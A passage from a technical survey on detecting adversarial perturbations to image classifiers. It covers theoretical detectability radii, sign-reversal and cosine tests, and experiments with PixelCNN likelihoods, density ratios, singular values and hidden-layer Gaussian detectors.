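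A defender who doesn't know the pattern can check the squared length of the input instead. The squared length averages n for clean inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2n), and any pattern fixed in advance raises the average by nr². In *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, Smirnov finds that this check detects the pattern once r is well above $n^{-1/4}$. With n = 3,072, error rates of 10% require an r of about 0.26.

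An adversary who sees X before perturbing it can defeat the length test. The adversary can move some values towards zero, which shortens the input, and others away from zero, which lengthens it, until the length is typical of clean data.

Seeing the data first also helps an adversary in a related problem. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied how many samples a tester needs to decide whether a Gaussian has mean zero when an adversary has corrupted a small share of them. In very high dimensions, with 1% of the samples corrupted, the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many samples against an adversary who sees the data as against one who commits beforehand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the optimal test against the weaker adversary takes too long to run, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every fast test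 needs the larger number of samples against either adversary. Seeing the data also gives the adversary no such advantage when the task is to estimate the mean rather than test it.

### Defining the detectability radius

Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can We Spot a Fake?*, put the question in general form. The adversary has a fixed set T of allowed changes, which they call tricks. After seeing X, the adversary picks a trick t from T and submits X + rt, where r sets the scale. A test is a region A of the input space: the defender accepts inputs inside A and flags those outside. The test works if

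$$P(X \in A) \ge 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad P(X + rt \in A \text{ for some } t \in T) \le 0.1$$

The second condition counts a miss whenever any trick would get past the test. It therefore assumes an adversary who knows A and always finds a successful trick if there is one. If the adversary must instead choose a trick t in advance, the defender only needs $P(X + rt \in A) \le 0.1$ for each t separately. This is much easier to satisfy, because each input may have some trick that works even if no single trick works often.

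The detectability radius r(T) is the supremum of the scales at which no region A meets both conditions. At every scale above r(T), some test works, and tests might also work at some scales below it. Mendelson and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if detection is possible at one scale, it is possible at every larger scale.

The scale r is the minimum size of the adversary's change, unlike an attack budget, which is a maximum. If T included making no change, the adversary could submit X itself and no test could succeed. The theorems therefore don't rule out a smaller change that escapes detection and still fools the classifier.

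### When a proximity test works

The test that Mendelson and colleagues propose is geometric. The defender accepts an input x if it is closer to the origin than to every point rt, and flags it otherwise. This is a generalised likelihood ratio test of "no change" against the best-fitting trick. Written out, the defender accepts x if

$$\langle x, t\rangle < \tfrac{r}{2}\|t\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

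where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

The test's miss rate is at most its false-alarm rate, whatever the adversary does. If X + rt passes, the test's condition gives $\langle X, t\rangle < -\tfrac{r}{2}\|t\|_2^2$, which means that −X fails. Since −X has the same distribution as X, this happens no more often than a false alarm. The defender therefore only has to keep false alarms rare.

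False alarms are rare when r/2 is comfortably above the scaled Gaussian width of T:

$$\bar{w}(T) = \mathbb{E}\, \sup_{t \in T} \Big\langle X, \frac{t}{\|t\|_2^2} \Big\rangle$$

This is the average, over clean inputs, of the best alignment between the input and any trick. Dividing by the squared length gives short tricks more weight, because they are harder to detect. If ρ is the length of the shortest trick, both error rates are below $e^{-u^2/8}$ whenever

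$$r \ge 2\bar{w}(T) + \frac{u}{\rho}$$

For error rates of 10%, u is about 4.3. The result holds for any set of tricks, and the extra term is usually much smaller than the first.

### Hiding a change by reversing signs

Mendelson and colleagues also show that twice the width is the right threshold for what they call highly symmetric sets. If such a set contains a perturbation, it also contains every vector that changes the same coordinates and is at least as long. For these sets, just below $2\bar{w}(T)$, the adversary can make perturbed inputs statistically indistinguishable from clean ones.

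In the main example, the adversary can add any vector of length at least r. The scaled width is then the average length of X, about √n, so the threshold is about 2√n. The adversary can hide a change of about this size by submitting −X, which has exactly the same distribution as X and is about 2√n away from it. For n = 3,072, this distance is about 111. The theorems imply that, with error rates of 10%, changes are undetectable for r up to about 109.5 and detectable for r from about 115. In this example, the proximity test only checks whether the input is longer than r/2.

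The adversary can also make smaller changes than replacing X with −X. Rotating X about the origin by some angle, in a random direction, preserves its length and again gives a standard normal input. By choosing the angle, the adversary can make the change any length up to twice the length of X. The perturbed inputs have the same distribution at every size, so the size of the change can't be estimated from them.

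The adversary can also reverse the signs of only some coordinates, provided that the choice depends only on their magnitudes. In independent standard normal data, the signs are independent fair coin tosses whatever the magnitudes, so reversing them this way doesn't change the data's distribution. If the adversary instead reversed only the negative values, every value would be positive and the defender would notice at once.

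An adversary who may change at most s coordinates therefore does best to reverse the signs of the s largest in magnitude. The detectability radius is then of order $\sqrt{s \ln(en/s)}$, where e ≈ 2.718. The ten largest of 3,072 standard normal values typically have magnitudes between about 3 and 3.8, so reversing them makes a change of length about 20, much shorter than 111 but concentrated in 0.3% of the values. In this case, the proximity test checks whether the sum of the squares of the s largest values is unusually high.

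### Changes of exactly ±r in every value

For perturbations like those of FGSM, the set of tricks contains all vectors with entries of 1 and −1. This set is not highly symmetric, because the adversary can't make some entries larger than others, so only the detection half of the theory applies. The scaled width is √(2/π), about 0.80, for every n. The proximity test flags an input when the average magnitude of its values is above r/2. For n = 3,072, the test's guarantee starts at r = 1.67.

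Smirnov calculated how well the adversary can hide a change of size r. On a grid of points spaced r apart, a change of ±r moves each value to a neighbouring point, so the adversary has to exchange probability between the even-numbered and odd-numbered points. If both sets carried equal probability, the exchange could leave the distribution unchanged. For a normal distribution, their probabilities differ by at most about $2e^{-\pi^2/(2r^2)}$ of the total, which is 1.4% for r = 1 and about five parts in a billion for r = 0.5.

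The adversary can leave any values that fall in this small surplus unchanged, which keeps the data exactly normal. If r is small enough, probably none of the n values falls in the surplus, so every value moves by exactly r. As n grows, the adversary can hide changes up to about $\pi/\sqrt{2\ln n}$ this way, while changes above about $\pi/\sqrt{\ln n}$ can be detected. For n = 3,072 and error rates of 10%, the adversary can hide changes up to about r = 0.8.

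Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, turned the detection side into a simple test. The defender computes

$$F_r(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi x_j}{r}\Big)$$

and accepts the input if the sum is positive. Adding or subtracting r shifts the angle inside each cosine by half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The perturbed input therefore scores exactly −F, whichever signs the adversary picks, and seeing X first gives no help at all.

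On clean data, each cosine averages $e^{-\pi^2/(2r^2)}$. This is always positive, but it is tiny when r is small, because the cosine then goes through many cycles across the bell curve and nearly cancels out. Both error rates are at most 10% if

$$r \ge \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\ln\!\big(n/(2\ln 10)\big)}}$$

For n = 3,072 this gives r ≈ 1.23. At that scale F averages about +118 on clean inputs and −118 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of about 39. This gap is wider than needed for 10% error rates because the proof uses a conservative inequality. A normal approximation suggests that r ≈ 1.10 is enough.

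| Changes of ±r in each of 3,072 values, 10% errors | r |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, pattern known to the defender | detectable from 0.046 |
| Fixed in advance, pattern unknown | detectable from about 0.26 |
| Chosen after seeing the input | can be hidden up to about 0.8 |
| Chosen after seeing the input, cosine test | guaranteed detection from 1.23 |
| Chosen after seeing the input, proximity test | guaranteed detection from 1.67 |

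The cosine test improves only slightly when images have more values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the guarantee falls from 1.23 to 0.97.

The defender also has to tune the test to the size of the change. Suppose the defender sets r = 1.5 and the adversary moves every value by 3. Each cosine then shifts by a full turn, so the score does not change. If the adversary moves every value by 0.75, each cosine shifts by a quarter turn, and the adversary can choose the direction of each shift so that every term is positive. The test still works if every value moves by an odd multiple of r, even if the multiple varies between values.

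A defender who doesn't know the perturbation size could repeat the test for many values of r. A strongly negative score would then also be some evidence of the size, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Real attacks rarely have the exact structure the test needs, since clipping reduces some FGSM changes and PGD can change many values by less than the budget.

### The focused width and the conjecture that Huang refuted

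Twice the scaled width can be far too high when a set of tricks lacks symmetry. Mendelson and colleagues give the example of all vectors of length 1 whose first coordinate is ½ or −½. The scaled width is of order √n because the other coordinates can line up with X in many ways. But every trick moves the first coordinate by r/2, which is 50 standard deviations at r = 100, so a defender who looks only at that coordinate will catch it.

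They therefore proposed a second quantity, the focused Gaussian width. The defender picks a symmetric set S of directions to check, such that every trick t has an inner product of at least 1 with some direction in S. The focused width is the smallest possible value of

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\, \sup_{s \in S}\, \langle X, s\rangle$$

over all such sets. In the example, the defender only needs the first coordinate axis, scaled by 2 and −2, which gives a focused width of at most 1.6 for any n.

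Mendelson and colleagues proved that the detectability radius is at most a constant multiple of the focused width. They conjectured that the reverse also holds, which would make the two equal up to constants for every symmetric set of tricks. Huang refuted this in July 2026. For changes of exactly ±r, the focused width is √(2/π) for every n, but the cosine test shows that the detectability radius shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. The focused width does not reflect this because it depends only on how far an input extends in certain directions, whereas the cosine test uses the regular spacing of the tricks.

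The refutation matters more for the theory than for images. At n = 3,072, Huang's bound of 1.23 is still above the focused width of 0.80, and it falls below the width only when n reaches about 25 million. The refutation does rule out a single geometric formula for what can be detected, at least one based on this width.

### Data that are not Gaussian

The detection theorems extend best to data that are not Gaussian. For any distribution and any symmetric set T of perturbations (one that contains −t whenever it contains t), Mendelson and colleagues prove that the proximity test has error rates of at most 1/u when r exceeds 2u times the scaled width, computed with the real distribution in place of the Gaussian. The proof is nearly the same as in the Gaussian case, because the symmetry of T means that a perturbed input can pass the test only if the original X would have raised an alarm. The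 same guarantee holds with the focused width.

This generality makes the guarantee weak. For error rates of 10%, the perturbation must now be 20 times as long as the width, instead of slightly more than twice. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical image lies about 14 from the average image. If the adversary may add any sufficiently long vector, the guarantee therefore starts at a length of about 280, but no change to a CIFAR-10 image can be longer than √3072, or about 55.

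The hiding results assume much more structure in the distribution. Reversing signs works only if it leaves the distribution unchanged, and the general version of the theorem requires independent, symmetric and bounded coordinates. Mendelson and colleagues leave open how far these conditions can be relaxed.

Huang's cosine test extends to other symmetric distributions but still requires independent coordinates. For Laplace data, which have a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than Gaussian data, the detection guarantee at n = 3,072 starts at about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.23 for Gaussian data. The threshold is lower because an adversary who has to move every value can't easily disguise the peak. Thresholds can therefore differ almost threefold between clean densities with the same mean and variance, so a Gaussian fitted to non-Gaussian data could give a misleading threshold.

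*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives the exact lowest error that any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes with arbitrary distributions, when an adversary sees each input and can move it by up to ε. The calculation pairs inputs from the two classes so that as many pairs as possible lie within 2ε. The adversary can move both members of such a pair to a point between them, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. The lowest possible error is half the share of inputs in these pairs. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the analysis to classes of unequal size, which would suit detection better because attacks are usually rare. Neither result gives a detectability radius, though, because the adversary may move an input by any distance up to ε, including zero.

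### What carries over to images

If pixels were independent normal values with a standard deviation of 0.25, the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 would be 0.13 standard deviations. An adversary who had seen the image could hide changes of up to about 51/255, so every common budget would be undetectable. The cosine test's guarantee would apply only to changes of 78/255 or more.

But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which can help the defender. If the clean data are Gaussian with a known covariance, the defender can rescale them to independent standard normal values. A perturbation's length after this rescaling is its Mahalanobis length. If an 8/255 perturbation, with an L2 length of about 1.74, lies along directions with a standard deviation of 0.015, its Mahalanobis length is about 116, just above the range in which an adversary can avoid detection. A defender who knew the covariance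 exactly could detect it even if the adversary had seen the image and knew the test. The adversary would have to keep to directions in which images vary more, and these may be less useful for fooling the classifier. The results for changes of exactly ±r do not carry over in this way, because rescaling makes equal steps in pixel values unequal.

Real images are not Gaussian even after rescaling. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined the same photographs at several resolutions. The volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially as the number of pixels grew. Many theorems on why adversarial examples exist assume that each class is spread smoothly over the input space, which these data contradict. The hiding strategies also suit real images poorly, because reflecting a photograph about the average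 image gives something like a photographic negative, which hardly resembles a typical photograph. This mismatch favours the defender, but it doesn't show that small perturbations are detectable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolutions, even though each class occupied less volume.

The theorems also assume that the adversary only needs to hide a change. A real attacker has to make the classifier err as well, usually with a change that people won't notice. Replacing X by −X, for example, may not alter the label, and many of the best strategies for hiding a change could be useless as attacks. The extra requirement can only reduce the adversary's options, so the detection guarantees still hold, and the hiding results become upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

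In some systems, an attack can be both harmful and hard to detect. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) falsified what a trained agent observed in four simulated control tasks. The false observations began from a mirror image of the true starting state and then followed the simulation's normal physics, so their distribution matched that of clean data. In a pole-balancing task, the agent's average reward fell from 500 to 30, yet the detector flagged 3.1% of attacked episodes, compared with 3.2% of clean ones. An unrestricted attack did more damage in all four tasks, but the detector flagged at least 95% of its episodes. Reflection was unusually easy in these tasks because they had at most 17 state variables and symmetric starting distributions, whereas an attacker on an image classifier has no such symmetry to exploit.

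## Experiments with densities of raw inputs

The detection theorems assume that the defender knows the density of clean data, but nobody knows this density for photographs. Experimenters have to learn it from examples or substitute something easier to estimate. The detectors below use only pixels as input, and nearly all the experiments use fixed attacks.

### A neural density of clean images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a neural network that goes through an image in reading order and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

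$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Papers usually report results in bits per value, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values, so a higher figure means a less probable image. Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, changing each value by at most 8/255. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 15% or less and made the images less probable under PixelCNN.

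To decide when to raise an alarm, Song and colleagues rank a new image among the N training images:

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p(x_i) \le p(x)\}}{N+1}$$

If 499 of the 50,000 training images are no more probable than a new image, the new image's p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Flagging every image with a p-value below 0.01 should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%, as long as PixelCNN hasn't overfitted its training images. It doesn't seem to have, since the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

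The p-values separated clean images from FGSM images well, and less well from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, whose perturbations are smaller. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) later measured detection rates using a PixelCNN, which gave clean test images an average of 3.02 bits per value. A threshold of 4.68 bits flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of images attacked by PGD at 8/255. The same threshold flagged none of the images from an attack that also optimised the likelihood.

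Random noise lowers the density too, not just attacks. Random changes of up to 8 levels made images much less probable, although the classifier's accuracy was still 87%. Song and colleagues also found that changes that raise an image's probability under PixelCNN are much harder to detect than changes that lower it. The p-value has the same limitation, because an image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1. The attacks that evaded Uesato and colleagues' detector made images more probable than the clean originals.

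PixelDefend is a purifier built on the same density. It replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels, then passes the image to the classifier. Song and colleagues combined it with an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on attacked images. Against the strongest attack they tried at 8/255, the combination reached 70% accuracy, compared with 32% for the best adversarially trained classifier alone. They expected the purifier to be hard to attack directly, partly because their own attempt took ten hours to produce 100 images and failed to fool it. However, Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack to cut the accuracy of a classifier with purified inputs from 75% to about 10%.

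### Texture and complexity

The 1% threshold was 1.66 bits per value above the average for clean images, or about 5,100 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Clean images therefore differ enormously in likelihood.

Much of this variation reflects how complicated an image is. An ideal compression scheme uses $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits for an image x, so images that compress well should have high likelihoods. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) uses this argument to explain the behaviour of normalising flows, networks that compute exact likelihoods through invertible transformations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) simplified images of random noise in steps until each was a single colour. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the simpler images, though none of them resembled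 a photograph.

Newer models behave the same way. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found a 97% correlation between a diffusion model's log-density and the information content of face photographs, measured by compressed file size. The model gave its highest densities to blurry and cartoon-like images, although its training data contained no cartoons. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable ImageNet photographs had single objects on plain backgrounds and the least probable had dense texture. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) summarises results from Guth and colleagues (2026), who also found that the log-probabilities of real images vary widely and depend on content. This variation with content is probably a real property of photographs, so a more accurate density model would not remove it.

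A rough calculation shows how this variation can hide a perturbation. Suppose the model predicts each value with a normal distribution of standard deviation s, and an attack moves the value by ε in a direction unrelated to the prediction error. The average cost then rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 s^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits per value}$$

An average of 3.02 bits per value corresponds to an s of about 2 levels, and 4.68 bits to about 6.

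| Change to each value | Added bits per value, typical image (s = 2) | Added bits per value, highly textured image (s = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 2/255 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 1/255 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A typical image has to gain 1.66 bits per value to cross the threshold. By this estimate, a change of 4 levels is enough, but a change of 2 is not. The calculation ignores how changed neighbours affect each prediction, and PixelCNN's predictions are not normally distributed, so the exact figures are unreliable. But for small changes unrelated to the image, halving the perturbation cuts the average shift in log-likelihood to a quarter, while the variation between clean images stays the same.

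Likelihoods can also mislead in the related task of detecting images unlike the training data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from the finding that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can give photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces the problem in diffusion models to the parts of the likelihood computed at low noise levels. This is a problem for adversarial detection because small perturbations should show up mainly at those levels.

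A two-sided test, which flags likelihoods that are either unusually low or unusually high, could help. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied one to house numbers and flat images with good results, but did not test it on attacks. Such a test would catch an attack that made an image far too probable, but would miss one that kept the likelihood near its usual value. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) studied attack detection directly and attributed most of the practical problems to likelihood itself. Another option is to model hidden-layer features instead of pixels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020), a Gaussian mixture fitted to such features could separate a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, which PixelCNN could not do from pixels.

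### Estimating the ratio directly

A ratio of perturbed to clean densities should cancel much of the effect of texture. Gondara (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates*, estimated the ratio without fitting either density. The method looks for a function r that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[r(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[r(x)\big]$$

where a and b are the two sets of images. Apart from a constant, this is half the average squared error between r and the true ratio $p_a/p_b$, so the defender can minimise it using only averages over the two samples.

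Gondara estimated the density ratio between 100 clean images and 100 FGSM images, repeated this 100 times, and did the same with two sets of clean images. Here the clean density is the numerator, so larger ratios indicate an attack. On CIFAR-10, the average ratio was 1.0 for two clean sets, 1.9 for attacks at ε = 0.1 and 26 at ε = 0.3. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, the corresponding averages were about 1.3, 1.8 and 20.7.

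These perturbations are very large. An ε of 0.1 is about 26/255, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. An ε of 0.3 is about 77/255, far above Bouniot and colleagues' limit of 30/255 for recognising a CIFAR-10 image. The ratio had already fallen most of the way to its clean value at 0.1, so the method may have little signal to detect at 8/255.

Gondara also reported success with a single attacked MNIST image at ε = 0.3, for which the ratio averaged 22.2. But the ratio averaged 6.5 for a single clean image, compared with about 1.3 for a set of 100 clean images. If these averages also come from 100 repetitions, their confidence intervals imply that individual results had a standard deviation of about 6.5 for both clean and attacked images, enough for their ratios to overlap. Gondara tested whether the averages differed but gave no false-alarm or detection rates. Tests on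 sets of inputs have since improved, and Zhou and colleagues detected attacks at 4/255 almost every time with only ten queries.

The ratio is also a poor measure of perturbation size unless the defender knows the attack. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-sign attack aimed at a chosen class gave an average ratio of 10 at ε = 0.05, while ordinary FGSM gave an average of 2 at ε = 0.1. Gondara then reduced ε until the ratios for attacked and clean images differed by only 0.05, and the classifier still misclassified the attacked images.

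### The smallest singular values

Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, replaced the density of the whole image with the distribution of a single number. A greyscale image is a matrix, which the singular value decomposition writes as a sum of simple patterns. The singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \ldots$ give the strength of each pattern. In most images the first few are much larger than the rest, because neighbouring rows and columns are similar. A perturbation that lacks this regularity has a large relative effect on the weak patterns, so Kumar's test adds up their squares:

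$$\rho = \sum_{i \ge m} s_i^2$$

The sum starts at the first position m where, in 95% of the training images, the singular value is at most 1% of the largest one. The test flags an image if ρ is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of its values on the training images, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. Setting the thresholds requires no attacked images.

On MNIST, the test detected every image attacked by FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with momentum, at ε from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it detected 90% at 0.01 and 0.03 but only 78% to 81% at 0.3. This drop is puzzling, since a larger perturbation should move ρ further from its normal range. The false-alarm rate is also high for practical use, where attacks are usually rare.

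Kumar explains that the test failed against FGSM at ε = 0.0001 because the shift in ρ is of order ε². On MNIST, the upper threshold for ρ is 0.0027. If an attack changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.01, the squared changes add up to 0.078, about 29 times the threshold, so the test can succeed even if only a fraction of this ends up in the weak patterns. At ε = 0.0001, the squared changes add up to 0.0000078, less than 1/300 of the threshold. This failure matters little for ordinary image files, because a change of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about a fortieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

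### Training a detector on artificial perturbations

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* fits a Gaussian to the perturbations instead of the images. The method runs FGSM on clean images, subtracts the originals, and estimates the mean and covariance from 1,000 of the differences. For each training batch, it randomly varies the mean and covariance, draws artificial perturbations, and adds them to half of the images. A mask confines the changes to edges in prominent parts of the picture, because attacks that use generative models concentrate their changes there. A neural network then learns to tell altered images from untouched ones. The Gaussian only supplies training data, and the finished detector does not compute a likelihood ratio.

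The method is meant to catch attacks that the network never saw in training, on the grounds that the perturbations of all attacks have similar distributions. The proof measures similarity with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If no perturbation is longer than ε, each has to move at most ε to reach zero, so the distributions of any two attacks are at most 2ε apart.

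This bound is true but gives very little information about detection. It applies equally to harmless random noise within the budget, and a distribution with no perturbation is within ε of every attack. Closeness alone can't explain why a detector would flag unseen attacks but not clean images, or show that random variations on one Gaussian cover the patterns that real attacks produce. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

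*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports strong results against fixed attacks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with perturbations of size 4/255, its detector had an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.994 for eight attacks it had not seen. On CIFAR-10, it detected about 98% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. EPSAD, an earlier detector based on a diffusion model, had a higher AUROC on most of the ImageNet attacks but took 397 seconds to process 100 images, while the newer detector took about 5.

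| Type of attack | AUROC of the new detector | AUROC of EPSAD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| CDA, which uses a generative adversarial network | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| M3D, which uses a generative adversarial network | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.151 |
| Printed glasses, against face recognition | 0.9999 | 0.926 |

EPSAD's AUROC of 0.151 against Diff-PGD means it usually rated attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to keep its images realistic, which may also make them look more typical to EPSAD's own diffusion model. If so, EPSAD has the same blind spot as PixelCNN. The new detector avoids it here, but partly because its designers knew what such attacks look like. Without the step that restricts changes to edges, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.72 on four of the five generative attacks.

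Smaller perturbations were harder to detect here too. A detector trained at 4/255 had an AUROC of 0.997 against PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, but 0.955 at 2/255. Training at both sizes raised the AUROC at 2/255 to 0.992, so the mismatch in size caused part of the drop. Changing the dataset lowered the AUROC much more. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of about 0.41 on ImageNet, worse than guessing. However, a detector trained on ImageNet images with perturbations modelled on CIFAR-10 reached about 0.99. The drop on ImageNet therefore came from the network's model of clean images rather than its model of the perturbations.

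The paper also tested attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, which lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to between 0.90 and 0.92. These attacks gave both goals equal weight, so a different balance might have done more damage.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow on pairs of attacked and clean images. The network learns to predict a velocity, the direction and distance from an attacked image to its clean original. At the start of the path, the ideal prediction is the negative of the average perturbation consistent with the image. *FlowPure* uses the squared length of this velocity as the alarm score, so the score is in effect an estimate of perturbation size rather than a likelihood.

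When the network was trained on PGD, the score detected PGD images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, and detection improved as the perturbations grew. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes smaller changes, and even a flow trained on it generally detected them less well than BEYOND, an existing detector that compares each image with altered copies of itself.

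## Experiments with added features

Most density-based detectors model added features, usually the activations of the classifier's hidden layers, instead of pixels. These activations often have fewer dimensions than the image and show how a perturbation affects the classifier. The results below are for fixed attacks.

### How a small change grows

To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the activations of a hidden layer by Jδ, where J is the matrix of the activations' derivatives with respect to the input. J stretches some directions and shrinks others. Suppose it stretches one direction of a CIFAR-10 image 20-fold and shrinks the other 3,071 to a tenth. A perturbation of length 1 along the stretched direction moves the activations by 20. Random noise of the same length has only about 0.018 of its length in that direction, so it moves them by about 0.37. An attacker who follows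 the classifier's gradient tends to find the stretched directions because the output is most sensitive to them.

A successful attack also has to move the last hidden layer's activations across a decision boundary, since the classifier computes its label from them. The defender can therefore compare these activations with those of clean inputs that received the same label. If an attack makes the classifier label a whale as a turtle, the whale's activations lie on the turtle side of the boundary, but they may still be unlike those of real turtles. However, a strong attack may push them into the middle of the turtle cluster.

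In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, Zheng and Hong (2018) fitted a Gaussian mixture model to each class's activations in the fully connected layers, using only clean images. Their detector rejects an input if its density under the predicted class falls below that class's threshold. They compared it with Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce and flags inputs that are too far from it. The test images, which included small greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, came from FGSM attacks on a different classifier.

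| FGSM ε | MNIST, hidden-layer mixture | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, hidden-layer mixture | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.775 |
| 0.2 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.940 |
| 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

The mixture and Defense-GAN have about equal AUROCs for large perturbations, but the mixture's is much higher at ε = 0.1. Zheng and Hong attribute this to small changes growing from layer to layer. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect, because Defense-GAN differs in both method and features.

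Not every network amplifies perturbations in this way. A 2025 paper on the MeetSafe detector measured how far FGSM moved the activations of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. In a network trained with reverse cross-entropy, which teaches it to give all the wrong classes equal probability, the normalised shift grew from 0.29 after the first group of layers to 0.51 after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, it was 0.66 after the first group and 0.48 after the fourth, though the uncertainty in both figures was large enough to explain the difference. The best layer for a detector may therefore depend on how the defender trained the classifier.

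### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, had already tried a kernel density estimate on the last hidden layer. If φ(x) is the vector of activations and $X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class t, the estimate is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

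If the width σ is too small, clean inputs fall into gaps between the training points, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs the shape of the class.

Density alone can miss an attacked image that lands close to real members of its new class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, based on dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, normally only during training. They left it on, ran each image through the network T = 50 times, and measured how much the vectors of class probabilities $y_t$ varied:

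$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|y_t\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\Big\|_2^2$$

If every run gives the same class a probability of 1, U is 0. If half the runs choose one class with certainty and the other half choose another with certainty, U is 0.5.

Uncertainty and density respond to different attacks. When an iterated version of FGSM stopped as soon as the label flipped, uncertainty rose for 83% of CIFAR-10 images and density fell for 76%. When the attack continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4% of images, because the classifier was confident in the wrong label, but density fell for 99%.

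A logistic regression on both features did better than either feature alone. Its AUROC over all attacks was 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The test was harder than most because the detector also had to accept images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. However, Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on the same attacks they used for testing.

Larger perturbations were not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, FGSM perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.74, and the AUROC was 0.72. Perturbations from the iterated attack that stopped early had an average length of 0.48, but the AUROC was 0.81. A high score from this kind of detector is therefore poor evidence of a large perturbation unless the defender knows which attack was used.

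### Choosing the shape of the density

In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a simpler density, with one Gaussian per class and the same covariance matrix for every class. For each layer ℓ, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the activations $f_\ell(x)$ to the nearest class mean, and a logistic regression combines the layers:

$$d_\ell(x) = \min_c\, (f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c})^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c}), \qquad s(x) = b + \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell(x)$$

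The defender needs attacked examples to learn the weights α, although the Gaussians themselves require only clean data.

The shared covariance has a theoretical justification. When every class has the same Σ, the quadratic term in the log-density is the same for all classes and cancels out in any comparison between them. What remains is

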